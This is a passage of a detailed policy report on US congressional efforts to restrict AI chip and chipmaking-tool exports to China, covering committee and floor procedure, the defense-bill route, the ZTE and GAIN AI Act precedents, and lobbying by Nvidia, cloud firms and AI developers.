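Commerce would have 150 days to issue the rules. If an allied country did not adopt matching controls, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's machines. The United States can claim authority over foreign machines that contain American parts or depend on American technology. McGuire told Reuters that the act would still ban the use of American technology in several advanced tools that companies can now sell to China, though negotiators had softened the original version.

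The new controls would apply to a whole country rather than to particular factories, so a Chinese buyer couldn't avoid them by saying a machine was for older chips. They would exempt a factory that exists when the law takes effect, as long as its owner still owns and runs it and has its headquarters and ultimate parent outside the listed countries. This should protect the Chinese plants of South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, but not those of SMIC.

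Allies might not comply. The Dutch government has said it cannot accept a law that extends American controls beyond American borders. Under CoCom, each government enforced the rules on its own companies, and the American sanctions on Toshiba showed how much anger punishing a foreign company directly could cause.

The companies may have to comply even if their governments object. ASML makes the light sources for its immersion machines in San Diego and could not easily replace them. The only other established maker of immersion machines is Nikon of Japan, so Washington has few companies to persuade. This argument is weaker for bonding machines, because companies in the Netherlands, South Korea, Singapore and elsewhere make them, and some may need fewer American parts.

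In the longer run, the act could lead ASML to design machines without American parts, as European satellite manufacturers did in response to the satellite law. A lithography machine is far harder to redesign than a satellite, so ASML could hardly do this within a few years. The act also wouldn't remove the immersion machines that Chinese factories already own, so it would slow the growth of Chinese chip production but not stop it.

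### A sale of H200s and a sale of Blackwell chips

Suppose a Chinese cloud company wants 10,000 H200s and 10,000 B200s for a data center in China, and Nvidia applies for both licenses on February 1, 2027. Under the rules in force in December 2026, the H200 order would go through these steps:

1. Nvidia shows that the order meets the January 2026 conditions, including the 50 percent cap and the ban on military users.
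2. BIS sends the application to Defense, Energy and State, which have 30 days to respond. If they disagree, an interagency committee takes up the case, and a department that loses there can appeal, ultimately to the president. The rules allow 90 days in all, which would be May 2, not counting pauses for missing information.
3. If BIS approves, it issues the license. It does not have to tell Congress first.
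4. The chips pass through the United States, where a laboratory tests a sample and the government collects its 25 percent fee. The buyer also needs a Chinese import license.

The B200 order would go through the same review but start with a presumption of denial. BIS would almost certainly refuse it. The bureau could still make an exception or adopt a new policy within days.

Now suppose the president had signed the December text on December 20, 2026. The same officials would decide on the H200s. If they agreed on March 15 to approve the order, Commerce would send Congress the application and the proposed license that day and could issue the license on March 30 at the earliest. Members could question officials or publicize the sale before then, but to stop it they would need a new law, which the president could veto. BIS could no longer drop the 50 percent cap by rule, because the cap would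 be in the statute.

Commerce would have to refuse the B200 order even if all four departments and the president supported the sale. It could not change the threshold until June 20, 2028. If it then raised the threshold above a TPP of 36,000, Nvidia could apply again, and Congress would presumably get 15 days' notice before any approval.

The company might instead try to rent 10,000 B200s from a Malaysian data center. Their combined TPP would be 360 million, or 30 times the threshold in BIS's November rule. Under that rule, the exporter already needs a license to ship chips for this purpose. The December text would also require a license for the rental, even if the chips were already in Malaysia. But Busan Ilbo describes the provision as a license requirement, not a ban, as do Shepardson and Freifeld. On that reading, Commerce could let the company rent the same chips in Malaysia that the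 law would bar Nvidia from selling to it.

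## How a chip bill moves through committees and floor votes

A stand-alone chip bill becomes law only if both chambers pass it in identical words and the president signs it or Congress overrides his veto. In 2025 and 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved four of the main chip bills by wide margins. The full House then voted on only one of them, the Remote Access Security Act, as a stand-alone bill, and none had become law by early December 2026.

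| Bill | Introduced in the House | Foreign Affairs Committee vote | How far it got on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | April 7, 2025 | 51–0 on April 9, 2025 | Passed the House 369–22 on January 12, 2026, then went to Senate Banking |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | December 18, 2025 | 42–2 on January 21, 2026 | Committee approval |
| Chip Security Act | May 15, 2025 | 42–0 on March 26, 2026 | Committee approval |
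| MATCH Act | April 2, 2026 | 36–8 on April 22, 2026 | Committee approval |

Each Congress lasts two years, and any bill still unfinished at the end dies. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. A sponsor can reintroduce a bill in the next Congress, but it starts over at the first stage and the earlier votes no longer count.

### From introduction to markup

Any House member can introduce a bill. The Speaker then refers it to a committee, normally on the advice of the House parliamentarian. Bills on dual-use export controls go to Foreign Affairs. If a bill touches another committee's subject, the Speaker can send it to both, which lets a second chair hold it up. A bill to help BIS recruit technical experts went to Foreign Affairs and also to Oversight and Government Reform, according to LegiList, a site that tracks legislation. The 2001 export bill had to get past six extra committees.

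The chair decides whether the committee takes up a bill, and most bills die because the chair never takes them up. Mast scheduled a markup of his own AI OVERWATCH Act 34 days after introducing it. Meeks had introduced a bill the same month to ban H200 sales outright, and it had not received a markup by then, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Huizenga waited more than ten months for a vote on the Chip Security Act. The vote came a week after the indictment of a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) noted that the case gave the bill new urgency.

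House members can bypass a committee chair with a discharge petition, which forces a floor vote if 218 of them sign it. But a majority-party member who signs one publicly defies the party's leaders, so petitions rarely succeed.

At a markup, the chair usually offers a replacement for the whole text, and members amend that. Mast's replacement for the AI OVERWATCH Act contained the two-year ban on Blackwell sales. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) describes the ban as part of a bipartisan agreement. Democrats supported the bill once it included the ban, according to *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026), from Sydney Kamlager-Dove's office. The two no votes came from Republicans Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia, neither of whom explained his vote at the meeting.

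A third Republican, Darrell Issa of California, voted "present", which counts for neither side. He told the committee that "Congress is not a good regulator". He wanted Congress to do its review at the start of a license application instead of the end, so that the review would not delay chip production.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the MATCH Act and 21 other measures in one day. Ten of the 22 passed without a no vote, according to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). Eight members voted against the MATCH Act, making it the third most contested.

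After a markup, the committee normally has to file a written report before the bill can go onto the House calendar, and a chair can also let a bill wait at this stage. The wtfvote.us page *Chip Security Act* lists the March committee vote as the bill's latest action.

### Why the two chambers use different committees

In the Senate, the same bills go to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. After the Second World War, Congress used export controls partly to hold down prices at home. The banking committees of both chambers handled price controls, so they wrote the Export Control Act of 1949.

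The House reorganized its committees in 1974 and gave export controls, along with other foreign economic policy, to Foreign Affairs starting in January 1975. The Senate reorganized its committees in 1977 but left export controls with Banking. Senate rules still list them among that committee's subjects, together with price controls, deposit insurance and public housing.

The division affects what members and staff know. House Foreign Affairs also reviews arms sales, so its staff already knows the procedure that Mast's bill borrows. Its usual witnesses are diplomats and former security officials. A week before the AI OVERWATCH markup, the committee held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Arms Race against the Chinese Communist Party". Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, has testified to the committee that Chinese scientists acknowledge their country's shortage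 of computing power, as Khawam reports.

Senate Banking's staff spends much of its time on bank regulation and housing, but it has relevant experience because the committee also handles economic sanctions and the screening of foreign investment. The committee hears from businesses more than from diplomats. When it examined chip controls on December 3, 2026, the only witness was Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, according to its hearing notice, *Protecting America's AI Advantage*.

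The list of subjects determines which senators get the first say on a bill, but not their opinions. Banking favored exporters in 2001, when its chairman, Phil Gramm, fought for looser controls, but that's much less true now. Banks, Warren and Pete Ricketts, the Nebraska Republican who sponsored the Senate's MATCH Act, all sit on the committee. Banks called the session with Huang "the most bipartisan hearing" he had taken part in, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

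Jurisdiction matters more for senators who don't sit on the Banking Committee. Tom Cotton chairs the Intelligence Committee and sponsored the Senate's Chip Security Act, but he can't vote on it in Banking, which is responsible for the bill. Even the bills' supporters on Banking needed the support of its chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina. He first signaled support for the chip measures on the day of the Huang hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

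### The House Select Committee on China

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party did some of the investigative work behind the House bills. The House created it in January 2023 by a vote of 365 to 65. It can investigate and recommend policy, but it has no legislative jurisdiction, so the Speaker cannot refer bills to it and it holds no markups. *Trump is giving China's Xi a warm welcome* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, describes the committee holding hearings and campaigning for legislation. The Senate has no equivalent committee.

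The committee's work on the MATCH Act is an example. On April 16, 2026, it heard from Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank. He compared selling China the best AI chips to "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race", according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). That week the committee also published a report on how China builds up its chip industry. The report recommended passing the MATCH Act, and Foreign Affairs approved the bill on April 22, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*. The report gave members new evidence to cite just before they voted, though it cannot have inspired the bill, which Baumgartner had introduced three weeks earlier.

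The committee may have done more to prompt the Chip Security Act. It says the bill responded to concerns from its investigation of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, according to The Tribune's *US panel advances chip security act to curb smuggling of AI semiconductors*. Committee members can also work on bills through their other roles. Moolenaar, the chairman, cosponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act, for example.

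The select committee doesn't write the final text, so it has less reason to work through exporters' complaints or check whether Commerce could administer a rule. That work falls to Foreign Affairs.

### Getting to the House floor

Once a committee has reported a bill, the majority leader decides whether and when the House considers it. Most contested bills then go to the Rules Committee, where the Speaker's party holds nine of the 13 seats. That committee writes a "rule", a resolution that sets how long members can debate the bill and which amendments they can offer. The House has to adopt the rule before it can debate the bill.

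Members of the majority used to vote for their leaders' rules automatically. House Republicans now often vote against rules to punish their leaders or win concessions, according to Axios' *Johnson puts down GOP revolt that left House agenda in limbo* (2026). In one such revolt, over a stalled elections bill and other grievances, the House defeated a rule by 224 to 198 and most floor business stopped. E&E News' *Conservative rebellion keeps House floor frozen* counts 14 Republicans who voted with the Democrats. One was Steve Scalise, the majority leader, who did it so he could ask for the vote to be taken again, which only a member on the winning side can do. A chip bill that needs a rule can therefore stall because of a dispute unrelated to chips.

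A bill with wide support can avoid the Rules Committee through a procedure called suspension of the rules. Debate lasts at most 40 minutes, nobody can offer amendments on the floor, and the bill needs two-thirds of the members voting. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act this way. Members debated it for almost 14 minutes and voted about three hours later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026), a blog post. The bill needed 261 of the 391 votes cast and got 369.

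The majority's leaders also decide which bills are considered under suspension. The Remote Access Security Act passed its committee without opposition two days after it was introduced, but the House didn't vote on it until nine months later, according to dates on the tracking site Open States. Suspension speeds up bills the leaders are willing to pass, but supporters can't use it to force a vote the leaders would rather avoid.

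### One objection or sixty votes in the Senate

A bill that passes the House normally starts again in a Senate committee. The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, shows that the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and that the Senate has not yet passed it.

The Senate passes most uncontroversial bills by unanimous consent. Party leaders ask their members in advance whether anyone objects. If nobody does, the bill can pass in seconds without a recorded vote, but a single objection blocks unanimous consent.

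Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, said that almost all 100 senators supported his bill to keep Chinese cars out of the United States. He planned to ask for unanimous consent but backed off in September 2026 because Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, reportedly intended to object (Roll Call's *Vote on Chinese car imports bill sought as Xi meets with Trump*, 2026). A senator who shared the White House's view of chip controls could likewise object to a unanimous consent request for the AI OVERWATCH Act.

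If a senator objects, the majority leader can still bring up the bill, but opponents can filibuster it, which means refusing to let debate end. Supporters then need 60 votes for cloture, a motion to limit debate. They can't vote on the motion until the second day after they file it. If it passes, debate can continue for up to 30 more hours. Opponents can make the Senate go through this process twice, first on whether to take up the bill and then on the bill itself.

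If all 47 Democrats backed a chip bill, 13 Republicans would have to join them to reach 60 votes. That looks achievable for bills with this much Republican support, but the process can take a week or more, so the majority leader has to decide that a chip bill deserves the time more than nominations and spending bills do.

The minority party can ask for a vote but cannot schedule one. Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer pressed for votes in September, as Roll Call reported, and on November 10 he called for passage of the AI OVERWATCH, MATCH and Chip Security acts (IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs*, 2026). By then, supporters in both parties were counting on passing the bills as part of the annual defense bill.

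### Agreement between the chambers and signature

If the House and Senate pass different versions, they have to agree on one text. One chamber can accept the other's version or send it back with changes, or the two can appoint a conference committee to negotiate. Conference committees are now rare for ordinary bills, partly because senators can filibuster the steps needed to set one up.

The AI OVERWATCH Act had separate House and Senate texts. A compromise between them would need another vote in each chamber and could face another filibuster in the Senate.

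The bill then goes to the president. If he neither signs nor vetoes it within ten days, it becomes law, unless Congress has adjourned, in which case it dies. This is called a pocket veto, and Bush used one in 1990. A separate chip bill that reached Trump in the last week of December 2026 could die the same way, because that Congress would end before the ten days ran out.

### Support by party, and why it did not bring floor votes

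No Democrat voted against the AI OVERWATCH Act in committee or the Remote Access Security Act on the House floor. Republicans cast all 22 votes against the Remote Access Security Act. About 170 Republicans, or nearly nine in ten of those voting, supported it, judging by how many members of each party voted on the next two bills that evening. Those two bills, which extended trade preferences for African countries and Haiti, drew 43 and 45 Republican no votes, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of January 12, 2026* (2026).

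The MATCH Act divided the committee more. The committee's summary gives only vote totals, but two other votes at that markup split 25 to 19, almost certainly Republicans against Democrats. If so, at least 17 Republicans and 11 Democrats voted for the MATCH Act. The American Institute of Physics page *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* counts 19 Republicans and nine Democrats as House cosponsors.

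Republicans were willing to restrict what Trump could do next, but not to formally criticize what he had already decided. At the AI OVERWATCH markup, Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, proposed adding a "sense of Congress" that selling H200s to China endangers national security. The committee rejected the clause along party lines, even though it would have been purely symbolic.

A floor vote on the AI OVERWATCH Act would have been a harder test than the committee vote. Forty-five members took part in the committee vote, and most of them had chosen to work on foreign policy. On the floor, every House Republican would have had to take a public position on a bill that the White House's AI adviser opposed. Leaders often protect their members from such votes, and they have more reason to when the president belongs to their party. Axios called Scalise key to whether the bill got a floor vote and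 reported that he had taken no position on it when it left committee.

The one chip bill that reached the floor, the Remote Access Security Act, supports this explanation. It would only give BIS a new power, so members could vote for it without taking anything away from the president. The other three bills would each require the administration to do something. But four bills are a small sample, and House leaders may also have seen little point in using floor time on measures that could pass as part of the defense bill. The votes don't rule out either explanation.

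Support among Senate Republicans is harder to count, because the Senate dealt with these bills mainly as part of the defense bill. It appears to have grown in November 2026, after reports that a suspected Chinese intelligence operation had targeted Huang. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reports that many Republicans signaled support for tighter controls, possibly enough to override a veto. Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican on the Banking Committee, predicted that "Chairman Elizabeth Warren" and several of his Republican colleagues would pursue the issue even if Trump pressed his party to drop it. Warren is in line to lead the committee when Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, and she could then schedule markups.

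## Why chip measures are attached to the annual defense bill

Sponsors attach chip measures to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) because Congress passes it every year. A measure inside it doesn't need its own floor time or a separate 60 votes in the Senate, and the president can veto it only by vetoing the whole bill. Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has gone through the NDAA, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus 2026).

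Congress treats the NDAA as must-pass largely out of habit. It has finished one for 65 fiscal years in a row, and neither party wants to break the run. The bill sets defense policy and authorizes spending, but separate bills provide the money. Many of the powers it renews expire on September 30, and Congress usually misses that date. The fiscal 2026 bill became law 78 days into the fiscal year. Presidents have vetoed the NDAA six times. After the first five vetoes, Congress changed the bill and passed it again. It overrode the sixth, by Trump, in January 2021.

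Thornberry (2021), a former chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, writes in *The National Defense Authorization Act* that members propose more amendments to the bill as they lose other chances to legislate. In the fiscal 2016 cycle, members filed 355 amendments for the House floor, and the Rules Committee let them offer 135. In the fiscal 2021 cycle, they filed 752, and the committee let them offer 407.

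### How Congress writes the bill

The House and Senate Armed Services committees each write a version of the annual defense bill, the House committee in public and the Senate committee mostly in private. Each version then goes to the floor, where members approve many amendments in bundles with little debate. In the Senate, the chairman usually offers a manager's amendment, a package of additions worked out with other senators. This amendment can replace the committee's whole text.

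Congress then has to turn the two versions into one. A conference committee traditionally did this, but Congress didn't use one for four of the five bills from fiscal 2022 to fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026). Instead, the chair and senior minority member of each chamber's Armed Services Committee negotiated in private, along with their staffs. In 2025 the four members were Mike Rogers and Adam Smith in the House and Roger Wicker and Jack Reed in the Senate. The rules that discourage a conference committee from adding new subjects don't apply to these talks, so the four can include a measure that neither chamber has passed.

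The administration tries to influence the talks by sending Congress its objections. Thornberry says the administration's list for the House bill in 2020 ran to 13 pages and covered nearly 60 issues. The negotiators have to guess which objections would lead to a veto.

Both chambers then vote on the finished text. Members cannot amend a conference report, and in practice they can't amend a privately negotiated text either. The negotiators released the fiscal 2026 text on the night of December 7, 2025, and the House passed it three days later. The text was more than 3,000 pages long, according to MeriTalk, a technology news site. A member who disliked one provision, or wanted one that the negotiators had dropped, could only vote against the whole bill, including a 3.8 percent pay raise for the troops.

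### Why other committees have to agree

The House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees have jurisdiction over export controls, not the Armed Services committees. A House Armed Services member who wants to add a provision under another committee's jurisdiction typically has to bring a letter from that committee's chair. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains that the chair uses the letter to waive the right to have the bill referred to his own committee, because a referral could delay the bill. No permanent House rule requires the letter. Thornberry describes it as a tradition that the Armed Services Committee adopts by unanimous consent at the start of each markup.

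A similar custom governs the final talks. In November 2025 Rogers said that negotiators add outside measures when "the four corners of the committees of jurisdiction agree", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*. The four corners are the chair and senior minority member of the responsible committee in each chamber. For a chip measure in 2025 or 2026, they were Brian Mast and Gregory Meeks of House Foreign Affairs and Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren of Senate Banking. Any of the four could keep the measure out of the bill by objecting, as long as the negotiators followed the custom.

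Scott wanted to add a housing bill to the fiscal 2026 NDAA. Democrats on the responsible committees in both chambers supported adding it, but French Hill, the Republican chairman of House Financial Services, did not. The Washington Examiner's *NDAA text neglects IVF expansion and housing but includes China restrictions* (2025) reports that the negotiators left it out. In the same talks, Mast held up the repeal of sanctions on Syria before dropping his objections.

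Rogers was explaining why he opposed a ban on state AI laws. Trump and House Republican leaders wanted the ban in the bill, but the ban failed. That suggests the custom is strong, although many in both parties also opposed the ban for other reasons. In December 2026 Scott gave his consent, which allowed lawmakers to put three chip measures in the fiscal 2027 bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

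### The ZTE penalties in 2018

In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies for seven years from selling parts to ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. ZTE had sold American technology to Iran and North Korea and had deceived officials after settling the case. It depended on American parts and soon announced it was halting operations. In May Trump said he was working with President Xi Jinping to get the company back into business. Commerce then agreed to lift the ban if ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its management and accepted American monitors.

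Senators Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, and Tom Cotton wrote an amendment to reverse the ZTE settlement by automatically restoring the penalties when the defense bill became law. To lift them again, Trump would have had to certify to Congress that ZTE had met certain conditions, according to the Office of Sen. Chris Van Hollen's *Van Hollen Announces Bipartisan ZTE Amendment on Defense Bill*. The Banking Committee had already approved an earlier version. The amendment went into the manager's package, and the Senate passed the bill in June. The House version would only have stopped the government from buying ZTE's products.

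Two days after the Senate vote, Trump met Republican lawmakers to try to save the settlement. In July a group of senators wrote to the leaders of the Armed Services committees asking them to keep the penalties (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Urge NDAA Conferees to Include ZTE Ban*, 2018). The negotiators dropped the penalties on July 19 but kept the ban on government purchases, which also covered Huawei.

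People involved gave several explanations for why Congress dropped the amendment to reverse Trump's deal with ZTE. Congressional sources told Foreign Policy (*Congress Caves to Trump in Fight Over China's ZTE*, 2018) that the Congressional Budget Office had counted the loss of ZTE's fine, which they put at $1.3 billion, as a cost, so Congress would have had to take the money from programs such as retirement or health benefits. Another congressional source believed the estimate but said Democrats had been happy to use it as an excuse. An aide quoted in Fox Business' *Congress abandons bid to reverse Trump deal with ZTE* said the negotiators thought the Senate had intruded on the administration's decisions. Thornberry, then the House Armed Services chairman, saw the amendment as a separation-of-powers problem.

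Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the amendment, said the negotiators had dropped the ZTE penalties in return for a deal on stricter reviews of foreign investment. The dates fit his account. The treasury secretary and Republican lawmakers agreed on the reviews on a Tuesday, and the negotiators dropped the penalties that Thursday, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress to leave Trump's deal with China's ZTE untouched* (2018). The budget estimate is a weaker explanation, because Congress could have covered the cost if enough negotiators had wanted the penalties.

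The final bill contained both the investment law and ECRA, which gave the executive branch permanent power over dual-use exports. Before passing the bill, Congress had removed a provision limiting how Trump used that power.

### The GAIN AI Act in 2025

Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren filed the GAIN AI Act, which put American chip customers ahead of Chinese ones, as an amendment to the Senate defense bill on September 2, 2025. Within three days it was in Wicker's manager's amendment, which surprised much of Washington's technology lobby, according to Punchbowl News' *Inside the Hill's chips clashes*. In a letter to congressional leaders, Neuffer (2025), president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, complained that senators had added it "outside the regular order of a committee review process". He sent copies to Scott, Warren, Mast and Meeks, the four people who were supposed to agree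 to it under the clearance custom.

The GAIN AI Act was also proposed as an amendment to the House bill. The House passed its version on September 10 without that act, the Remote Access Security Act, or the Chip Security Act (Akin, *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions*, 2025). The White House tried and failed to get Senate Republicans to drop the GAIN AI Act. On October 9, senators adopted Wicker's package by unanimous consent and passed the bill, so they never took a recorded vote on the act alone.

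Four weeks later Banks introduced the act as a stand-alone bill with five cosponsors, including Cotton and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader. This reversed the usual order, in which a sponsor introduces a bill first and then tries to attach it to a larger one. It was still pending the following March.

By mid-November, White House officials were calling House members, including Majority Leader Steve Scalise, to keep the act out of the final text. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) put its chances at "slim to none". In early December, two people familiar with the talks told Nextgov/FCW that it would probably be left out (*Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it*, 2025). The text released on December 7 did not contain it.

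Contemporary reports quote no congressional leader explaining why Congress left out the GAIN AI Act. *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a Bloomberg article reprinted in Transport Topics, describes the outcome as a win for Nvidia, which had the White House's support. Rogers's statement about the four corners concerned state AI laws, and the articles don't report whether a committee leader refused to clear the GAIN AI Act.

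The House bill had no similar provision, which made the act easier to drop but can't be the whole explanation. Limits on American investment in Chinese technology were also only in the Senate bill, and the negotiators kept them. Lawmakers had tried to pass such limits a year earlier and failed after Elon Musk intervened.

The investment limits became law as the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. It gives the Treasury Department clear authority over American investment in Chinese AI, chips and supercomputing, and authorizes $150 million a year for two years to administer the rules. President Biden had started a similar program under IEEPA in 2023. The law leaves the administration considerable discretion. Bloomberg Government's *Military Policy Bill Moves Closer to Passage* (2025) says the bill would "let" the administration bar investments.

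Several other China measures that survived restrict what the government buys or uses. Kraus lists bans on DeepSeek's AI in the Defense Department and on its app in the intelligence agencies' national security systems. The law also limits the Pentagon's purchases of batteries with Chinese parts, starting in 2028, and blocks some Chinese biotechnology companies from government-funded contracts. None of these measures stops an American company from selling to China. In 2018, the negotiators likewise kept the ban on government purchases from ZTE but dropped the ban on selling to it.

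### Removal without a vote

| | ZTE penalties | GAIN AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Senate vote on the bill that contained the measure | 85–10, June 18, 2018 | 77–20, October 9, 2025 |
| What the House bill had | A ban on government purchases | Nothing similar |
| Main objectors | Trump and some of the negotiators | The White House and Nvidia |
| Release of the final text without it | July 23, 2018 | December 7, 2025 |
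| House vote on the final text | 359–54 | 312–112 |
| Senate vote on the final text | 87–10 | 77–20 |

No member had to vote openly to remove either measure. In 2025 the Senate passed versions of the defense bill with and without the GAIN AI Act, both by 77 to 20.

Thornberry credits the NDAA's success partly to a process "most of which is in full view of the public". That fairly describes the House stages, but not the negotiations in which he and the other negotiators dropped the ZTE penalties. Still, the removal of those penalties in 2018 was easier to follow than the removal of the GAIN AI Act in 2025. In 2018 Trump lobbied Republican lawmakers in person, aides gave reporters the negotiators' reasons, and the members of a formal conference committee signed the result. In 2025 the White House began working against the act before the Senate had voted, and there was no conference committee.

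The ZTE case is also the clearer example of negotiators overriding the Senate, because the Banking Committee had approved a version of the measure and senators had argued about the settlement for weeks. The GAIN AI Act had not gone through any committee, and a senator could accept Wicker's package without having an opinion about chips. Negotiators can reasonably defend dropping such measures, since both parties vote for the NDAA partly because its managers remove provisions that could sink it.

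A measure is more likely to reach the final bill if both chambers have passed it, but negotiators can still drop it. In 2025, both versions of the bill would have blocked some of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's changes to the names of Army bases. The House version covered nine bases and the Senate version three, and the negotiators dropped both provisions.

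## How companies and advocacy groups lobby on chip bills

The technology industry is divided over the chip bills. Nvidia and AMD want to sell chips to China. American cloud companies and AI developers buy the same chips, and some compete with the Chinese companies that would otherwise get them. Both camps talk mostly about national security but also have commercial reasons for their positions.

| Bill | Companies that could gain | Companies that could lose |
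|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Cloud companies and AI developers, as American buyers | Nvidia and AMD |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | AI developers with Chinese competitors | Nvidia and AMD |
| Remote Access Security Act | AI developers with Chinese competitors | Cloud companies with Chinese customers |
| Chip Security Act | Sellers of tracking technology | Chip and server makers, which would bear most of the cost |
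| MATCH Act | Memory and chip makers with Chinese competitors | ASML and other toolmakers that sell to China |

### Where companies and groups stand

Nvidia has the most at stake. Its revenue from China was about $17 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2025, before the government restricted the H20. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act, arguing that the Commerce Department should handle export controls alone. "One source in the government to enforce laws I think is plenty," he said, according to Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*. AMD has said less. One of its filings, a *Lobbying Report* (2026), lists the GAIN, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security acts without giving a position on any of them.

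The cloud companies are Nvidia's biggest customers, and the GAIN AI Act would have given them priority over Chinese buyers. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft supported the act publicly and that Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff of its support. Microsoft also endorsed the AI OVERWATCH Act. Khawam names Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle as companies that could have qualified for that bill's license exemption for American-owned data centers abroad. Cloud companies have reason to oppose the Remote Access Security Act, which would require them to screen their customers and turn some away.

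Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the most outspoken AI company in favor of export controls. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared selling AI chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers that are short of computing power, so the controls also help its business. Critics point to the same kind of interest when Nvidia argues for exports. Anthropic's interest doesn't make its security argument wrong or insincere.

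Some advocacy groups that favor controls have ties to companies that sell chips or AI models. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a political group that supports chip export controls among other AI policies. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, helps lead the group and is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigned for the GAIN AI Act. On the right, supporters of the AI OVERWATCH Act include the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, and American Compass, which wants an economic policy less devoted to free trade.

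The MATCH Act divides the industry differently. Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips, has reportedly pressed for the act, which would slow its Chinese competitors because they need imported machines to expand. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research would gain if Dutch and Japanese competitors had to follow the same rules, but any new ban covering all of China would reduce their own sales. ASML already works under Dutch controls and would mostly lose sales.

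These divisions create problems for trade associations such as the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include both Nvidia and Micron. The association objected to the GAIN AI Act in 2025, and in March 2026 it called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster said Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's questions. If he is right, the association publicly doubted something its most valuable member thought it could do, although an association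 also has to consider smaller members that might find tracking harder.

### What companies report spending

Federal law requires organizations that lobby to file a report every quarter. They state how much they spent, which issues and bills they lobbied on, and which chambers and agencies they contacted. The companies reported these amounts, in millions of dollars:

| Company | 2025 | April to June 2026 |
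|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 17.89 | 4.36 |
| Microsoft | 9.36 | 2.69 |
| Nvidia | 4.97 | 1.25 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.97 |

The annual figures for Amazon and Microsoft come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Amazon's quarterly figure comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Microsoft's quarterly figure and Anthropic's total for 2025 come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The quarterly figures for Nvidia and Anthropic come from *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), by Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics.

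Nvidia's lobbying spending grew quickly from almost nothing. In the first quarter of 2024, it paid two outside firms $80,000 each, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*. It spent about $700,000 in all of 2024 and seven times as much in 2025. It also hired BGR, a large lobbying firm, which put five people on the account, according to Legis1.

Nvidia (2026) listed $1.29 million in lobbying spending and five staff lobbyists in its own report for the first quarter of 2026. Four of the five had worked in government, two for Republicans and two for Democrats. One had been legislative director for Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee before Mast. The lobbyists contacted both chambers, the Commerce and Treasury departments and the National Security Council about subjects including the Chip Security, AI OVERWATCH and Remote Access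 Security acts.

A company reports one total for all its lobbying, so its reports don't show what it spent on a particular bill. SEMI (2026), the trade group for makers of chipmaking equipment and materials, spent $470,000 in the second quarter. Its report lists the MATCH and Chip Security acts along with dozens of other subjects, including tax credits, chemical rules and the right to repair machines. SEMI doesn't have to state whether it supports a bill. Anthropic reported lobbying on export controls in the same quarter, but the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic's own models in June, so some of that lobbying was probably about those models rather than chips.

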